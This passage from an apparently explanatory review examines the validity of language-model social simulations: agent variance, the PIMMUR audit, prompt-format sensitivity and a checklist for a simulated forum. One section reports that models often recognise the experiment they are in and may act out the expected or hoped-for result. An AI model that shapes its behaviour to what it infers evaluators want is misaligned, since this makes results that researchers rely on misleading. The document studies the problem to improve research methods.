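Wu and colleagues asked more specifically whether researchers had checked how much their agents differed. They chose 21 papers from 2023 to 2025 that had appeared at leading AI conferences or were highly cited. About ten of these are also in Larooij and Törnberg's review, so the two reviews aren't independent.

Fourteen of the papers compared agents with people, and all of them checked the average. Only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found it lower than in people. None claimed to match the human variance.

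Nine papers asked questions that require a lot of heterogeneity, such as how opinions polarise. Wu and colleagues count four of these as having checked both the average and the variance, but note that one of the four used variance to test the stability of its own system and didn't compare it with real data, so three is a fairer count. One of the three, Liu's fake-news study, compared its agents with published findings, and its variance was too low.

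The two reviews report different findings on sensitivity analysis, in which researchers change a simulation's settings to see whether the result holds, probably because they applied different standards. Wu and colleagues found at least some sensitivity analysis in 20 of 21 papers, but in nine of those 20 it was only partial. Larooij and Törnberg write that none of the 35 papers they reviewed did the necessary analysis and that most relied on a single run.

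Wu and colleagues' sample is too small and selective to show how common these problems are across the field. They also had no agreed threshold for how much variance is enough, so a simulation with 90% of the human variance and one with 5% would both count as "low". They suggest that researchers agree on a threshold or derive one by pooling past results, but a single threshold is unlikely to suit every question.

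### Six requirements

The largest audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), applied six requirements to 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. Its researchers drew up the requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR, after a pilot review of 39 papers.

| Requirement | What it means | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, personalities or roles | 85% |
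| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 93% |
| Memory | Agents retain information from one round to the next | 84% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents toward the behaviour under study | 47% |
| Unawareness | The model can't work out what the experiment is about | 38% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the result with evidence about people, not only with a theory | 36% |

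These percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge. Altogether, 91% of the studies failed at least one requirement and only 14 clearly met all six. The high failure rate partly reflects the number of requirements. If studies met each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, only 38% would meet all six.

The profile requirement is the most relevant to heterogeneity, but the audit tested it very leniently. A study passed if it gave agents any one of six kinds of attribute, such as an occupation or a personality trait. The village where everyone gets up at seven would pass, so the 85% shows little about how differently agents behave.

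The figure for minimal control is also uncertain, because it depends on ratings by six language models. GPT-5.6 Terra classified 28% of the studies as meeting the requirement, while Gemini 3.7 Flash classified 73% as meeting it. In a check on 33 simulations, the models' agreement with people, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.49, partly because the models often misclassified personality traits as steering. Studies that give agents distinct personalities could therefore be rated lower for doing so.

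### When a model recognises the experiment

To test unawareness, the PIMMUR researchers gave each study's instructions to six models from 2026 and asked them to infer what the simulation was about and what result to expect. Three language models graded the answers. The six models recognised the experiment in 65% of cases overall, in 95% of cases for textbook economic bargaining games, and in 8% of cases for simulations of crowd movement.

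Older models had recognised 51% of the experiments in the pilot review. The researchers conclude that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. This is plausible, but the pilot covered different papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of experiments.

Recognising an experiment can affect a model's answer because its training text often includes the result too. Suppose a researcher tells the fisherman's agent that nine neighbours have all given the same wrong answer to an easy question, then asks for his answer. This closely resembles famous conformity experiments. In the descriptions of those experiments in the training text, many participants go along with the group, so "I agree with the others" is a likely continuation whatever the persona. Training to be helpful may add to this effect if the model infers which result the researcher hopes for. Similarly, the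 psychologist Martin Orne reported in 1959 that the effect he was studying appeared only in human participants who could state his hypothesis.

Agents that act out a known result would also tend to behave alike, since they would all be copying the same result. But a model that can name an experiment when asked may not think about it while playing a villager, so agents' reasoning during a simulation is better evidence. In one study that the PIMMUR researchers repeated, agents cited the theory it was testing. The researchers suggest using models trained only on old texts, which wouldn't know about later experiments, but they haven't tried this.

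### What changed when researchers reran the studies

The PIMMUR researchers repeated five simulations after changing them to meet the requirements. Liu's fake-news study had failed the minimal-control requirement because its prompt told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%, so the instruction had inflated the effect but didn't account for all of it.

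The corrected agents weren't necessarily more varied. When the fake news was about science, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator, they used what the model had learned in training. In nearly every run, all of them rejected the story within five rounds, whereas a human crowd would probably include some people who believed it.

Another of the five studies tested a theory that groups of three people avoid unbalanced friendships, in which one person is friends with two people who are enemies. When the prompt stated who was friends with whom, 61% of groups ended up balanced. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, only 34% did, because agents tended to stay friends with both sides. This resembles the excessive politeness of Smallville's residents.

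Even the original 61% may not have been evidence for the theory. Three relationships that can each be friendly or hostile form eight patterns, and five of them count as balanced. Coin tosses would therefore produce balance 62.5% of the time. (The baseline would be lower if one agent could regard another as a friend while the other regarded it as an enemy.)

The researchers also tested some of the changes to this study separately. Letting agents interact made almost no difference. Giving them diverse profiles lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 points, and hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered it by 26 points. These effects probably overlap, since all the changes together lowered it by only 26 points. Still, differences between agents' profiles can evidently affect what happens in a group.

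Two further results weakened. Agents passing a message down a chain distorted it faster once the prompt stopped telling them to be accurate. Agents also followed the majority less when they heard others' opinions in a discussion instead of reading a tally. But a simulation of how friendships form gave much the same result when agents could no longer see how many friends the others had. A few agents still gathered far more friends than the rest.

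The researchers reran studies that had released their code and had failed on minimal control or unawareness, so the share of results that weakened can't be applied to all 576. The reruns also mostly compare one simulation with another. They show that the original results depended on the prompts, but by the researchers' own realism requirement, showing that the new results are more accurate would take human data.

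### Changing only the format

Changes to a prompt that keep its meaning can also alter the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) that nobody should claim more from a simulation than tests of its stability support. They published a fuller set of such tests in October 2026 in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*.

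One test uses ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. The researchers gave agents the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise points, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 98% of the time when given the paragraph and 23% when given the bullet points. The largest difference between any two formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek might have concluded that format has little effect.

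Interaction made the problem worse for three of the four models and reduced it for DeepSeek. Changing from the paragraph to bullet points altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against programs with fixed strategies, compared with 75 when it played another GPT-5.2 agent. This is probably because two cooperative agents keep rewarding each other, while a single defection invites retaliation.

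This sensitivity to format may help explain some contradictory findings. Wu and colleagues cite one study in which language models kept cooperating with partners who often defected, and another in which a single betrayal could make them defect permanently. The two studies also used different models and games, so format is only one possible cause.

The second test simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI. The researchers measured how strongly agents preferred to interact with others who shared their opinion, from 0 (no preference) to 1 (interacting with nobody else). Switching the personas between bullet points and prose changed this score by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 but only 0.002 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

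The two papers don't fully agree. In the earlier one, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber, but changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. The later paper reports the opposite. Perhaps the researchers compared different settings, but the disagreement is a good reason to repeat robustness tests as well.

Ye and colleagues expect some changes to a simulation to affect its result. Agents on a more segregated network should form stronger echo chambers, so a different result there helps define where a claim applies. If adding bullet points changes the result, the result may come from the software. A simulation can pass such tests and still be unrealistic, as it would be if all twenty villagers got up at seven whatever the format or model.

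### How much a modest claim needs

Defenders of simulations reply that pilot studies and the search for hypotheses don't need this much checking. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) say their simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* is meant to generate hypotheses, not predictions. It covers the companies that build AI models and the organisations that test, fund and regulate them. In the simulation, keeping test questions secret usually brought a model's scores closer to its users' satisfaction, but sometimes moved them further apart. Language models play the organisations, while consumers follow fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on language models reproducing the variety of human consumers.

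The published record partly supports the defenders, since many researchers were already fairly modest in their claims. Wu and colleagues judged that 18 of the 21 papers they reviewed made claims only about general patterns of group behaviour, not about exact quantities or individual paths.

Ye and colleagues ask even exploratory studies, which only suggest hypotheses, to show that a result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. This seems reasonable, because testing a hypothesis on people is expensive, and an effect caused by the prompt's formatting isn't worth the money. They would require much more of studies that explain why something happens, and the most of studies that recommend a policy. Some researchers already use simulations to evaluate public-health measures and platform rules, and the case for lighter checks doesn't apply to that work.

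### A checklist for a simulated forum

Suppose researchers simulate a forum with 100 members to test a moderation rule that stops anyone who has a comment removed for hostility from posting again that week. They want to claim that the rule would reduce hostile comments on a real forum of the same size.

On the real forum, five members write twelve hostile comments a week each and forty members write one each, for a total of 100. If moderators act immediately, the rule limits everyone to one, and the total falls to 45. In the simulation, each of the 100 agents writes one hostile comment a week. The total is again 100, but the rule has no effect because no agent would have written a second. A simulation with the right average can therefore miss a reduction of 55%.

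| Kind of realism | Does the claim need it? | Measure | Result that should stop the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | Partly, since agents must react plausibly to a suspension | People who know the forum read agents' posts from before and after one | Agents carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Human-likeness | Only if software detects the hostility | The software's error rate on real and simulated comments | It misses far more hostile comments in one set than in the other |
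| Individual fidelity | Not for the total, but essential for claims about particular members | Correlation across members between each person's later behaviour and their agent's | A correlation near zero rules out claims about who would improve or leave |
| Distributional realism | Yes, above all | Variance ratio, and the share of hostile comments written by the most hostile 5%, both measured after agents have interacted | The rule works with the simulated spread but not with the real one, or the reverse |

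Because there is no agreed threshold for variance, the last row uses a different test. The researchers can rerun the simulation, varying how evenly hostility is spread among the agents, to find the point at which their conclusion changes. They shouldn't make the claim if the real forum lies on the other side of that point, or if they don't know which side it is on.

Agents that start with the right spread of hostility may still not respond to the rule as people would. The best test is to simulate an earlier rule change on the same forum, preferably one the model can't have read about. If the simulation gets the direction of that change's effect wrong, the researchers should not go on to simulate the new rule.

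They should also remove any hint from the prompts that suspensions calm people down, and ask the model to guess what the study is testing. They should then repeat the simulation several times with different models, writing the personas as prose in some runs and as lists in others. If the rule reduces hostility in some versions and increases it in others, the researchers have no basis for predicting its effect on the real forum. They might still have reason to try the rule on a few of the forum's boards.
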